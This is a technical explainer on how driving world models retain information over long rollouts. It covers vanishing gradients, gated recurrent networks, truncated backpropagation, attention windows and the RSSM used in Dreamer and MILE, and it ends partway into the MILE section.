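# Long-horizon memory in learned driving world models: vanishing gradients, catastrophic forgetting and the limits of rollouts

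## What is a driving world model, and what does it need to remember?

A driving world model is a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will change, given what a vehicle's sensors have recorded and what the vehicle does next. Engineers use these models to generate training footage of rare situations, to let a driving system compare manoeuvres before choosing one, and to simulate the road when testing that system. *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traces the current form of the idea to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a recurrent network to predict what comes next in simple game environments. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step.

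*A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines a world model as a system that compresses sensor data into a latent state and rolls that state forward under hypothetical actions. The latent state is a list of numbers, far smaller than the images it summarises, that describes the scene, including where the lanes run, which cars are present and how they move. Guan and colleagues point out that this small size lets the network compute many possible futures in parallel, which helps when the current frame does not show whether an oncoming car will turn. In Feng and colleagues' formula for driving, the network takes camera images and lidar scans (laser measurements of distance) from a fixed number of recent frames and returns the next state of the scene and the vehicle's own next movement. Information from older frames can affect the prediction only if some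 part of the network carries it forward.

### A car approaching a junction

A simulated car approaches a junction where a bus stands at the kerb, a pedestrian is walking behind it, and the light is red. The world model receives the last few camera frames and an action, such as gentle braking, and predicts the frame a tenth of a second later, in which the bus is slightly larger and the light is still red. It then uses that frame as input when it predicts the next one, and so on. A long prediction built this way is called a rollout, and its length, in steps or seconds, is the horizon. At 10 frames a second, fifty steps give a horizon of 5 s. Once the recorded frames are too far back for the model to use, the only frames it has to work from are ones it generated.

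Closed-loop simulation puts a driving system into this process. In the loop that *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes, the driving policy (the network that steers and brakes) receives the images from all cameras and chooses an action or a path. The simulator moves the car accordingly. The world model generates what the cameras would see from the new position, and those images go back to the policy. If the policy brakes late at a junction, the next image shows the car further into it. *HorizonDrive* (2026) runs a similar loop and also gives the world model a detailed road map and boxes marking the other road users at each step. A simulator with such inputs does not have to remember where the lanes run, but it still has to keep the street's appearance consistent.

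The alternative is open-loop testing, which compares the policy's choices with a recorded drive that those choices cannot alter. *ZYT-World* (2026) argues against relying on it because open-loop scores miss the errors that build up as the car and its surroundings react to each other, while road tests are expensive and seldom meet the dangerous events that matter most. The paper's requirements for a closed-loop simulator therefore include staying coherent over long rollouts and when the car revisits a place by a different path.

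How long the simulation has to run depends on the event. Emergency braking is over in seconds, but *X-World 1.6* still starts the simulation some time before the event to give the policy time to perceive, decide and respond. Other tests take minutes because the policy may wait through a full signal cycle, creep forward in a queue, or miss a turn and come back to the same street. Cutting the rollout short removes the part in which an early mistake has consequences.

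### What has to persist, and for how long

Three ordinary cases give a sense of scale. The durations are round, illustrative figures. They are converted to frames at 10 frames a second, the rate of the training footage in *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a driving simulator built around a stored memory of the scene.

| What has to persist | Duration | Steps at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian out of sight behind a bus | 3 s | 30 |
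| The timing of a traffic light | 60 s (one cycle) | 600 |
| The look of a street, until the car returns from a drive round the block | 5 min | 3,000 |

The cases differ in what the simulator has to remember as well as for how long. The pedestrian keeps walking while hidden from view, so the simulator has to update their position without being able to check it. The light stays visible, but the simulator has to remember how long it has been red. For the street, it has to remember many details, such as shop fronts, parked cars and a skip by the kerb, which don't change but are out of view for most of the five minutes.

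Step counts also depend on the frame rate. At two frames a second, the drive round the block takes 600 steps, or fewer if the model generates several frames per step. A claim that a network "remembers 500 steps" therefore means little for driving unless we know how much time each step covers.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 s each, and found that about 30% of the road users in a scene are completely unobservable at any moment. It formally requires a system that has observed an actor to keep a representation of that actor at every later time when the sensors do not detect it. This definition suits both driving systems and simulators, but a simulator must also keep the actor's appearance consistent, so that a pedestrian who passes behind a bus reappears in the same coat.

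Longer spans are harder to test because the footage is short. A nuScenes scene covers 200 steps at 10 frames a second, a third of the light's cycle. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports its benchmark scores on those scenes and shows a 45 s generated video, 450 steps, as an example to judge by eye. The *WAM-Sim0.1* training set has 121,794 clips totalling about 1,000 hours, or roughly 30 s a clip. However much a network can remember, a clip of that length cannot show it a complete 60 s cycle. The 350 evaluation clips do include sequences chosen because a road user disappears for a long time and then reappears.

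### How much history driving planners use

Research on planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, gives some indication of how much of the past a driver needs. *PriorEye* (2026) observes that most systems that plan a path directly from sensor data use only a few seconds of that data. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the cues that decide critical manoeuvres within a window of 5 to 10 s, while standard policies process only 1 to 2 s. Its main example is the all-way stop, where cars proceed in order of arrival, so the planner has to know which came first.

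Liang and colleagues tested this on 20,000 open-loop clips in which a car stops and then moves off. With 1 s of history, the planner moved off when it should in 63.8% of cases. Supplying every frame from the past 5 s lowered the rate to 61.9%. It rose to 68.3% only when a trained module compressed those 5 s to about the size of the 1 s input, keeping what helped to predict the coming manoeuvre. They attribute the poor result with raw frames to the difficulty of finding the deciding cue among 6,400 tokens (the units in which the network reads images), and to the base model having trained on short histories. In 910 closed-loop scenarios of ordinary driving, the planner did about as well with 5 s of compressed history as with 2 s. Those scenarios included few stop-controlled junctions, so the evidence for the gain comes from the open-loop clips.

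Giving a planner more of its old plans can make its driving worse. In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a planner consult its own earlier planning states. The driving score, out of 100, rose from 88.2 with one state to 89.9 with four, then fell to 87.7 with eight. Blending in old plans without any selection produced collisions in 1.01% of cases, compared with 0.92% with no history. In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that using only the previous planning cycle, half a second old, gave a collision rate of 0.66%, compared with 0.83% for two cycles and 0.87% for four. They explain that an old plan is a prediction, which goes out of date as soon as the car brakes or sets off again. That is a good reason to distrust old plans, but a much weaker reason to distrust old observations, such as the sight of a pedestrian stepping behind a bus.

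What a system learns to remember from such observations depends heavily on what its training rewards. In *BeyondSight*, Papais and colleagues added a component that carries road users forward in time without using the images. Trained on the standard nuScenes labels, which leave out road users that the sensors cannot detect, the system scored zero at detecting hidden ones, with or without the component. After the researchers added labels for the hidden intervals, the component raised the score from 0.021 to 0.126 out of 1, and the complete system reached 0.249. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) instead keeps written notes on recent seconds. In one example, the notes record a pedestrian whom a crosswalk sign then hides from the camera.

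A simulator needs more than 5 or 10 s of memory. A planner on a real road can forget the shop fronts because the street will still be there when the car comes round again, but a closed-loop simulation has no real street to return to. If the simulated light turns green after 8 s because the network did not keep track of how long it had been red, a policy with a perfect 10 s memory will drive into the junction. Whether the test records a pass or a failure, engineers will learn nothing about the policy from it.

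### How researchers score generated video

Most papers on driving video report two numbers, FID and FVD. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise images turns every picture into a list of features. The method then computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the features vary together) for the real set r and the generated set g, and combines them:

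FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with identical statistics score zero, and lower is better. FVD, the Fréchet video distance, applies the same formula to features of whole video clips, so it is also sensitive to unnatural motion.

Neither FID nor FVD measures memory. FID ignores the order of the frames, so a film in which the bus turns from red to blue can score as well as one in which it stays red, provided that real streets contain both kinds of bus. FVD covers only the clips it is given, so if they last a few seconds it will miss a change that takes a minute to appear. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) makes the related objection that a rollout can look sharp and still be useless for decisions, for instance because it misrepresents how other road users behave. A low FVD over a long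 horizon is evidence that the picture has not decayed, but whether the pedestrian came back has to be checked separately.

### The claim, and four possible causes

In their 2024 survey, Guan and colleagues listed long-term memory first among the technical challenges for driving world models. They wrote that current models suffer from vanishing gradients and catastrophic forgetting, which "severely limit their long-term memory capabilities". They cited a 2013 paper by Razvan Pascanu, Tomas Mikolov and Yoshua Bengio on the difficulty of training recurrent networks for the first problem, and a 2017 paper by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues on overcoming catastrophic forgetting for the second. Both papers are older than the 2018 work that Guan and colleagues treat as the start of modern world models, and they report no measurements of their own linking either problem to a failed driving rollout.

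The survey reports that S4WM, a world model built on state-space layers (a newer relative of the recurrent network), generates high-quality output up to 500 steps, with a decline beyond 1,000. At 10 frames a second those would be 50 s and 100 s, one shorter and one longer than the traffic light's cycle, but the counts come from tests in simulated mazes. The claim is best read as describing the models of early 2024, when many of those in the survey's catalogue were recurrent.

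Suppose that in the junction rollout the pedestrian never comes out from behind the bus. At least four faults could produce that result:

- The network never learned to remember, because the training signal shrank on its way back through many time steps (the vanishing gradient) and so never linked the reappearance to the frames that explained it.
- The network had learned to remember but lost the fact during the rollout, when new information overwrote its hidden state (the fixed-size vector in which a recurrent network carries the past) or when the relevant frames left its context window (the stretch of recent frames that other networks read directly).
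- The network's weights, the numbers that training sets, lost a skill when engineers trained it further on new data, which is catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense.
- Small errors in each generated frame fed into the next and compounded, until the scene no longer held a recognisable bus for anyone to walk out from.

The survey covers vanishing gradients and catastrophic forgetting. It then comes close to describing the context-window limit when it notes that transformers, which use attention to look back at stored frames, become slow on long sequences. The passage leaves out compounding error, which Zeng and Dong describe two years later as a recurring failure of models that run on their own output.

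## Why do gradients vanish over long sequences, and what does a network fail to learn as a result?

The vanishing gradient, the first of the two problems that Guan and colleagues named, occurs during training. A network learns by comparing its prediction with the recorded frame, computing an error (the loss) and adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces it. The gradient is the list of numbers that gives this direction and its steepness. If the network predicts an empty pavement when the pedestrian reappears from behind the bus, the gradient has to travel back through thirty steps to the frame in which the network should have stored the pedestrian.

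### The gradient as a product

A simple recurrent network computes its hidden state h from the previous state and the new input u:

h_t = W tanh(h_{t−1}) + V u_t + b

The matrix W controls how the old state affects the new one, V does the same for the input, and b is a constant. The function tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same W, V and b at every step, so we can unroll it into one copy per step, where h_1 depends on h_0 and u_1, h_2 depends on h_1 and u_2, and so on. Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule to this unrolled network.

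Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, the paper that the survey cites for this problem, wrote the gradient in a form that exposes the difficulty. A small change in one state alters the next state by an amount that the Jacobian gives. For this network the Jacobian is

J_i = ∂h_i/∂h_{i−1} = W · diag(tanh′(h_{i−1}))

where diag places the slopes of tanh along a matrix's diagonal. The gradient of a late loss L_t with respect to an early state h_k is then

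∂L_t/∂h_k = (∂L_t/∂h_t) · J_t · J_{t−1} ⋯ J_{k+1}

There is one Jacobian for each step between the two moments. If no Jacobian can stretch a vector by more than a factor a, and a is below 1, then

‖∂L_t/∂h_k‖ ≤ a^(t−k) · ‖∂L_t/∂h_t‖

and the signal shrinks exponentially with distance. Both parts of the Jacobian can cause this. W may be small, and the slope of tanh, which is 1 at zero, falls to 0.42 at an input of 1 and to 0.07 at 2.

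The gradient for the weights is the sum of contributions from all the earlier steps. Contributions from more distant steps pass through more factors, so the total may be a normal size even though the distant past contributes almost nothing. As training continues, the network gets better at predicting whatever the last few frames can explain.

### What the numbers come to

With a = 0.95, a signal keeps 0.077 of its strength after 50 steps and about 7 × 10⁻¹² after 500. With a = 0.999, it keeps 0.61 after 500 steps. A difference of about 5% per step therefore decides whether the network can learn across 500 steps. The factors for the three driving cases in the previous section, at 10 frames a second, are as follows.

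| Factor per step | Pedestrian behind a bus (30 steps) | Traffic light cycle (600 steps) | Drive round the block (3,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1.01 | 1.3 | 390 | 9 × 10¹² |

Even a poor recurrent network gets a usable signal about the pedestrian, but for the light it needs factors very close to 1.

Sepp Hochreiter had worked out this decay in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991). The networks of the time mostly used the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so each factor along a path through the network stays below 1 unless the weight on it exceeds 4. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push the units to the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales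 recent and distant contributions equally.

*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (Hochreiter, 1998) reports later experiments that compared training methods on a task in which the network had to recall the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. A conventional method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps and in none when it was 10. Backpropagation through time failed in every trial at a gap of 100.

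One remedy is to update some units less often, so that a signal crosses a long interval in fewer steps. El Hihi and Bengio (1995) did this in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*. A unit that updates every tenth frame crosses the light's cycle in 60 steps, and if it keeps 0.95 of the signal at each step, 0.046 remains at the end. In their tests on sequences of up to 100 steps, adding slower levels made long dependencies easier to learn. A related method uses leaky units, which change only a little at each step. Bengio, Boulanger-Lewandowski and Pascanu (2012) point out in *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* that leaky units make the gradient vanish over a longer time but don't prevent it from vanishing.

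### Exploding gradients and clipping

If the factors exceed 1, the product can grow instead. The contributions from distant steps then swamp everything else, and a single update can throw the weights far from a good solution. Pascanu and colleagues describe the loss in such places as a valley with one steep wall. Their remedy, gradient clipping, sets a threshold θ for the length of the gradient g:

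if ‖g‖ ≥ θ, replace g with θ · g/‖g‖

Clipping limits the length of the update but keeps its direction. On MuseData, a polyphonic music dataset, it reduced the training error per time step from 8.25 to 6.54 and the test error from 7.11 to 7.00.

Clipping does not help when a gradient has vanished. In one experiment, a network saw two significant symbols, one at the start of a sequence and one in the middle, and had to report their order at the end. Beyond 20 steps, ordinary training failed with or without clipping. With both clipping and a penalty on changes in the size of the error signal at each step backwards, the network solved every case up to 200 steps. A single network trained on lengths of 50 to 200 also handled sequences up to twice as long as those in its training. A plain recurrent network can therefore learn to carry information for what would be 20 s of driving, though here the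 information was only two symbols. On a harder task from the same family, only one trial in eight succeeded.

### Why a reliable memory has a vanishing gradient

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that keeping every factor near 1 conflicts with storing information reliably. The paper asked that a network store a bit for any length of time, that irrelevant inputs not disturb the bit, and that gradient descent be able to train the network in reasonable time. For the kind of memory it analysed, the first two requirements rule out the third.

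Their simplest example has one neuron that feeds back on itself:

h_t = w tanh(h_{t−1}) + u_t

When w exceeds 1, the neuron has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, so it can store a bit as the sign of its state. At w = 1.25, the starting weight in one of their experiments, these values are about +0.89 and −0.89. Inputs smaller than about 0.08 can never flip the sign, however long they last. At the resting values the Jacobian is about 0.62, so after 50 steps the gradient has shrunk to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of its original size. Raising w to 2 lets the memory withstand inputs up to about 0.53, but the gradient is then multiplied by 0.17 at each step.

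In general, to hold a bit against noise, the state must stay in a region where the dynamics pull nearby states together. Outside that region, a small disturbance can grow until it pushes the state to the wrong resting value. Inside it, every step shrinks small differences between states. The gradient measures how such differences propagate, so it also shrinks with each step it passes back through. The contraction that protects the bit from noise therefore also weakens the gradient that training needs to learn from the moment the network stored it.

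Bengio and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a two-part system in which part A detects an event and part B remembers it. Until B can remember the event, an error that arrives late gives A almost no useful signal. Once B remembers reliably, its stable dynamics make the gradient reaching A vanish. In a driving model, A would be the layers that recognise a pedestrian stepping behind a bus, and B would be the hidden state.

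Bengio and colleagues (1994) argued that training becomes increasingly inefficient, not impossible, as the interval grows, and that starting on short sequences can help a great deal. Their proof also assumes that the network holds memories in stable resting states. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies*, trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and found evidence against the common belief that vanishing or exploding gradients during training always mean poor long-term learning. Some networks learned dynamics that the 1994 analysis doesn't cover, and the learning rate had a large effect on success. A measured vanishing gradient is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that a driving model has learned only short dependencies.

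### Gates and what they leave unsolved

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, started from the condition that a unit feeding back on itself passes the error unchanged if the slope of its activation function times its self-weight equals 1. A linear unit with a self-weight of 1 meets that condition and keeps its value until an input adds to it. They called this design the constant error carousel.

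On its own this unit is hard to train because the same input weight has to store the useful signal and then ignore all the later ones. The same conflict affects the output weight, which has to read the memory at one moment and leave other units undisturbed at the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, resolves this with gates, small learned functions that open and close access to the memory. In the form now common, the memory cell c follows

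c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, c̃ is the candidate for new content, the forget gate f decides how much of the old content stays, and the input gate i decides how much of the new to write. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, uses a single gate z for both decisions:

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, the gradient is multiplied by f_t in the LSTM and z_t in the GRU. If the gate stays at 0.999, the stored value and the gradient both shrink to 0.61 of their original size after 500 steps, as computed above. In the driving example, the network would store the pedestrian in a few cells, then keep their forget gates near 1 and input gates near 0 until the bus has gone. On Hochreiter's recall task with a gap of 100 steps, the LSTM succeeded in every trial. On a harder version, it learned to bridge 1,000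 steps after about 49,000 training sequences.

All this assumes that the gates already have the right values, and the network has to learn those too. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, traced the signal that teaches them. In a GRU, the gradient for a gate at step t is

∂L/∂z_t = δ_t ⊙ (h_{t−1} − h̃_t)

where δ_t is the gradient arriving at the hidden state from later steps. That δ_t is itself a long product of Jacobians. Before training has opened the gates, the product is small and so is the signal that would open them. Computing the gates from the current input alone, as some newer designs do, doesn't remove the difficulty.

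They tested this with sequences in which two tokens, one at each end, determined one of four labels. When every training example had this long gap, GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50% accuracy on long sequences, which is what a network scores if it recognises which pair of symbols is present and guesses the rest. The researchers then moved the two tokens into the last ten positions in 20% of the examples. Accuracy on the long cases rose to about 90% or more, while a plain recurrent network stayed near 50%. When only one of the two groups of symbols had short examples, accuracy on the other group also improved, though by less. Trained with short examples, the GRUs and LSTMs matched or beat the newer Mamba and xLSTM architectures. The networks had only ten hidden units and the task was artificial, but the result suggests that clips of pedestrians hidden for half a second could teach a driving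 model to remember one hidden for three seconds. There is no obvious source of short examples for the 60 s signal cycle, unless the footage includes lights with much shorter cycles.

The amount of training data also limits how long a dependency a network can learn. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives this limit for gated networks, and it depends on how fast a past input's influence on the weight updates decays. If the decay is exponential, each extra time step in the dependency multiplies the data required. When a network's gates cover a wide range of time scales, the influence decays more slowly and the network can learn longer dependencies.

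### Where engineers cut the gradient off

Backpropagation through time stores the network's internal values for every step until it has computed the gradient. For video, this soon exhausts memory, so engineers often use truncated backpropagation, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps τ. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) presents truncation as one way to limit exploding gradients in networks that run continuously, since the gradient has fewer steps over which to grow.

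Truncation puts a hard limit on what the network can learn directly. It removes every term more than τ steps back from the sum over past steps, so the gradient from those steps is exactly zero, even when the gates are near 1. With a cut at 50 steps, or 5 s at 10 frames a second, an error about the traffic light's timing can't reach the frame in which the light turned red if that was more than 5 s earlier.

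As a shortcut, engineers usually split each sequence into blocks, pass the hidden state from one block to the next, and compute gradients only within each block, which makes the problem worse. If the blocks are 50 steps long and the pedestrian is out of sight for 30, the disappearance and the reappearance fall in different blocks for 30 of the 50 possible starting positions. In those 60% of cases, the network gets no gradient linking the two events, even though they are less than a block apart.

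Truncation stops the network from learning from long examples, but it doesn't set a maximum length for memory, because the hidden state still crosses the cut when the network runs forward. A network that has learned from short gaps to keep its gates closed can keep them closed for longer than τ, just as the networks of Fan and colleagues extended a rule from short examples to long ones.

### Failing to learn and forgetting are different faults

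Vanishing gradients stop a network from learning to store a fact, but they don't erase a fact during a rollout, because the weights are then fixed and the simulator computes no gradients.

The one-neuron memory of Bengio and colleagues shows that a network can retain information even when its gradients vanish. With suitable weights, the neuron keeps its bit indefinitely against small noise, yet its gradient shrinks by 38% per step. An engineer could set those weights by hand, but gradient descent could hardly find them. Echo state networks need no gradient through their recurrent weights, which are set at random and never trained. Pascanu and colleagues note that information in these networks still dies out exponentially, because their designers usually keep the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix below 1.

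People confuse the two because in a linear network they obey the same mathematics. Without the tanh and the constant, the network becomes

h_t = W h_{t−1} + V u_t

and writing out the steps gives

h_t = W^t h_0 + Σ_{k=1}^{t} W^(t−k) V u_k

An input from step k survives in the present state through the matrix power W^(t−k). The gradient of a late loss with respect to the early state is

∂L_t/∂h_k = (∂L_t/∂h_t) · W^(t−k)

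which contains the same power. If W shrinks everything by 0.95 per step, then after 50 steps the state retains at most 7.7% of the original input and the gradient at most 7.7% of its original strength. El Hihi and Bengio made the same link when they described context moving forward and credit moving backward through the same long products.

Small changes to the one-neuron memory die out, but because of the tanh, a large input can still flip its sign, and the new sign lasts. A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. A trained recurrent world model is also nonlinear, so a small gradient alone doesn't show that a fact has gone from its state.

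### Why attention avoids the problem inside its window

Attention, the mechanism in transformers, gives each step direct access to earlier ones. Instead of passing the past through a chain of states, the network computes the output at step t as a weighted sum over the stored steps in its context window:

y_t = Σ_k α_{t,k} v_k

The vector v_k represents step k, and the weights α_{t,k}, which add up to 1, measure how relevant each step is. Through this path, the gradient with respect to v_k is α_{t,k}. It contains no product over the intervening steps, so a frame 500 steps back can receive as strong a gradient as the previous frame. The gradient still passes through the network's layers, but their number doesn't grow with the length of the video.

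Attention weights can still be tiny. A layer that attends equally to all 6,400 tokens of Liang and colleagues' raw 5 s input gives each token a weight of about 0.00016, no matter how recent its frame is.

Attention does worse than a recurrent network with truncated gradients on frames outside its window. Such a frame affects neither the gradient nor the prediction, because no hidden state carries information about it forward. A longer window would retain more frames, but Fan and colleagues note that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, so a window ten times longer needs about a hundred times the computation.

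### Long memory is hard to train even when the gradient survives

Recurrent networks avoid vanishing gradients when the factors that multiply the gradient at each step are very close to 1, but they then face another problem, which Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call the curse of memory. The longer a network remembers, the more its output changes when training adjusts its weights, even if no gradient explodes.

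A single linear unit shows why. Let

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + u_t

and feed it a constant input of 1. The state settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 for λ = 0.95 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Now let one training update add 0.0005 to λ. The first unit moves from 20 to 20.2, while the second doubles to 2,000. The sensitivity to λ is 1/(1 − λ)², or 400 in the first case and a million in the second. No Jacobian exceeds 1 here. The sensitivity comes from using the same λ at every step, so that a small change in it adds up over the whole length of the memory. A learning rate that suits the short memory will wreck the long one, and a rate small enough for the long one barely moves the short one.

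Zucchet and Orvieto examined several remedies. Normalisation scales the input down as λ approaches 1, so the state doesn't grow too large. Reparametrisation trains a different parameter, from which the network computes λ in a way that makes equal updates change λ less as it nears 1. A diagonal recurrence, in which each unit feeds back only on itself, gives each λ its own sensitivity. An optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can then compensate for each unit separately. State-space models combine several of these measures with carefully chosen starting values.

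LSTMs and GRUs have part of this protection by design. Their gates act on each unit separately, and each gate's value comes from a sigmoid, whose slope z(1 − z) shrinks as z approaches 1. For the linear unit above, this slope lowers the sensitivity at 0.999 from a million to about a thousand. But in Fan and colleagues' analysis, the same slope also multiplies the learning signal, so a gate protected from very large updates is also slow to change when its value is wrong.

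To test this account, Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear student networks to reproduce the output of a linear teacher network with adjustable memory length. Students with a full recurrent matrix performed worse as the teacher's memory grew, while those with a well-parametrised diagonal recurrence continued to perform well. Because the networks were linear and the data synthetic, the test isolates the training problem, but it does not show how much of that problem a driving model would face on real video.

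## What do recurrent world models for driving keep, and what do they lose?

Several recurrent world models for driving use the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Despite its name, the RSSM is a gated recurrent network, not one of the S4-style state-space models described in the next section. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the RSSM in 2018 and built their Dreamer agents on it. These agents learn a world model, then train a policy on rollouts inside it. The equations below come from DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

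### One step of the RSSM

The RSSM splits its latent state into two parts. The deterministic state h is the hidden state of a GRU and carries the past. The stochastic state z describes the current frame. In DreamerV3 it is a set of discrete variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. One step consists of

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

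where a is the action, x is the camera frame, and ~ means that the network draws a value at random from a distribution. The first line is the GRU, which adds the last frame's description and the last action to the memory. In the second, an encoder combines the memory with the new frame to give the distribution q, called the posterior. In the third, a predictor has only the memory to work from, and its distribution p is called the prior. Other small networks reconstruct the frame from h and z, and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

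While real frames arrive, the model uses the posterior. In a rollout, which Dreamer papers call imagination, there is no frame to encode, so the model samples from the prior, passes the sample to the GRU with the policy's action, and repeats. It does not need to generate images.

In f, the GRU computes new content from the old memory, the last sample and the action, and its gate sets how much of the old memory that content replaces. Once a pedestrian is out of sight, the network can store information about them only in h.

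Training minimises the sum of three losses over a segment of recorded experience:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred penalises errors in the reconstructed frame, the reward and the continuation. The KL divergence measures how much information the posterior has that the prior lacks, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The operator sg blocks the gradient, so L_dyn adjusts the prior to match the posterior, while L_rep makes the posterior easier to predict. The network could make prediction trivial by leaving information out of z. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by clipping both KL terms at 1 nat, so that neither term gives a gradient below that value.

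### Where the pedestrian can get lost

Suppose the pedestrian walks behind the bus at step 100 and should reappear at step 130, 3 s later at 10 frames a second.

The network may never store a distant pedestrian who disappears behind a bus. The stochastic state holds far less information than the image. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) tested an agent whose stochastic state had 32 variables with 32 values each, which can hold at most 160 bits, whereas its 64 × 64 colour image takes 98,304. A distant pedestrian also covers few pixels and so adds little to the reconstruction loss. Once they are out of sight, the loss depends only on the bus and the rest of the visible street. Keeping them in h helps only when they reappear at step 130, and only if the training segment contains both their disappearance and their reappearance. Clipping the KL divergence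 at 1 nat can also hide the error. If the network gives the reappearance a probability of one half and predicts the rest of the frame perfectly, the divergence is about 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold. However, other surprises in a street scene will often push the total above 1.

Even if the network stored the pedestrian, the updates from step 101 to step 130 can overwrite that information, since each one mixes in new content about the bus, the road and the car's own motion. A gate of 0.95 leaves 21% of the original value after 30 steps. A gate near 1 would preserve it, but the pedestrian is still walking, so a frozen position would put them at the wrong end of the bus. The GRU has to update the position at every step while keeping the fact that someone is there, or else store when they were walking and how fast, and track the elapsed time separately.

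Sampling can also degrade the model's record of the pedestrian during imagination. When real frames arrive, the encoder can correct a bad sample of anything the camera sees, but in a rollout the sample goes into h as if it were observed. If each step had a 2% chance of drawing a sample that contradicted the pedestrian's presence, only 55% of rollouts would still hold that fact after 30 steps. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every variable so that none becomes fully certain. With 32 variables, more than a quarter of steps would include at least one draw from the uniform part. The network trains with the same noise and can learn to tolerate much of it. Some of the uncertainty is also justified, because the pedestrian may have stopped to look at a phone. A single rollout in which nobody emerges is therefore weak evidence that the model's state has lost the pedestrian.

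### Training for six seconds, imagining for one and a half

DreamerV3 trains its world model on segments of 64 steps and imagines 15 steps ahead, which at 10 frames a second is 6.4 s and 1.5 s. The pedestrian's 3 s gap is shorter than a training segment, but by the same calculation as for 50-step blocks, the reappearance falls outside the segment 47% of the time. The traffic light's 60 s cycle is more than nine segments long. Information can still cross between segments because the agent saves its latent states with the recorded data and starts each segment from a saved state, but the gradient stops at the boundary.

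A policy can learn long-term behaviour from 15-step rollouts because a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that come after the rollout ends. Working backwards from the last imagined step T, the agent computes the return as

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}), with R_T = v_T

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, c is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it has ended, and λ = 0.95 sets how much weight goes to the imagined rewards. The discount γ is 0.997, so rewards count over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 333 steps, or 33 s of driving. Each rollout also starts from a state that the model computed from real observations, so errors have only 15 steps in which to build up.

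*Dream to Control* (2019), the first Dreamer paper, compared agents at several imagination horizons and found that the value estimate kept performance high even at short ones. A longer horizon can still help. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained with 50 imagined steps beat one trained with 25 by an average score of 3.9 to 2.0, and one trained with 10 by 3.6 to 1.8, but the longer rollouts filled the GPU's memory. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a horizon of 15 steps.

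The critic's only inputs are the recurrent state h and the latent state z. If a pedestrian is no longer represented in either, the critic values the street as though it were empty. Its single estimate of future reward can replace the rest of a rollout in policy training, but not in a closed-loop simulator, which has to generate the remaining frames.

### MILE: a recurrent state in simulated traffic

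*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILE, which learned a world model of this type and a policy together from 32 hours of expert driving in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with no reward signal. It used a GRU, a posterior and a prior much like Dreamer's, with a stochastic state of 512 continuous numbers. The training sequences had 12 frames at 5 frames a second, or 2.4 s, so none could show a pedestrian both disappearing and reappearing after being hidden for 3 s (15 frames).

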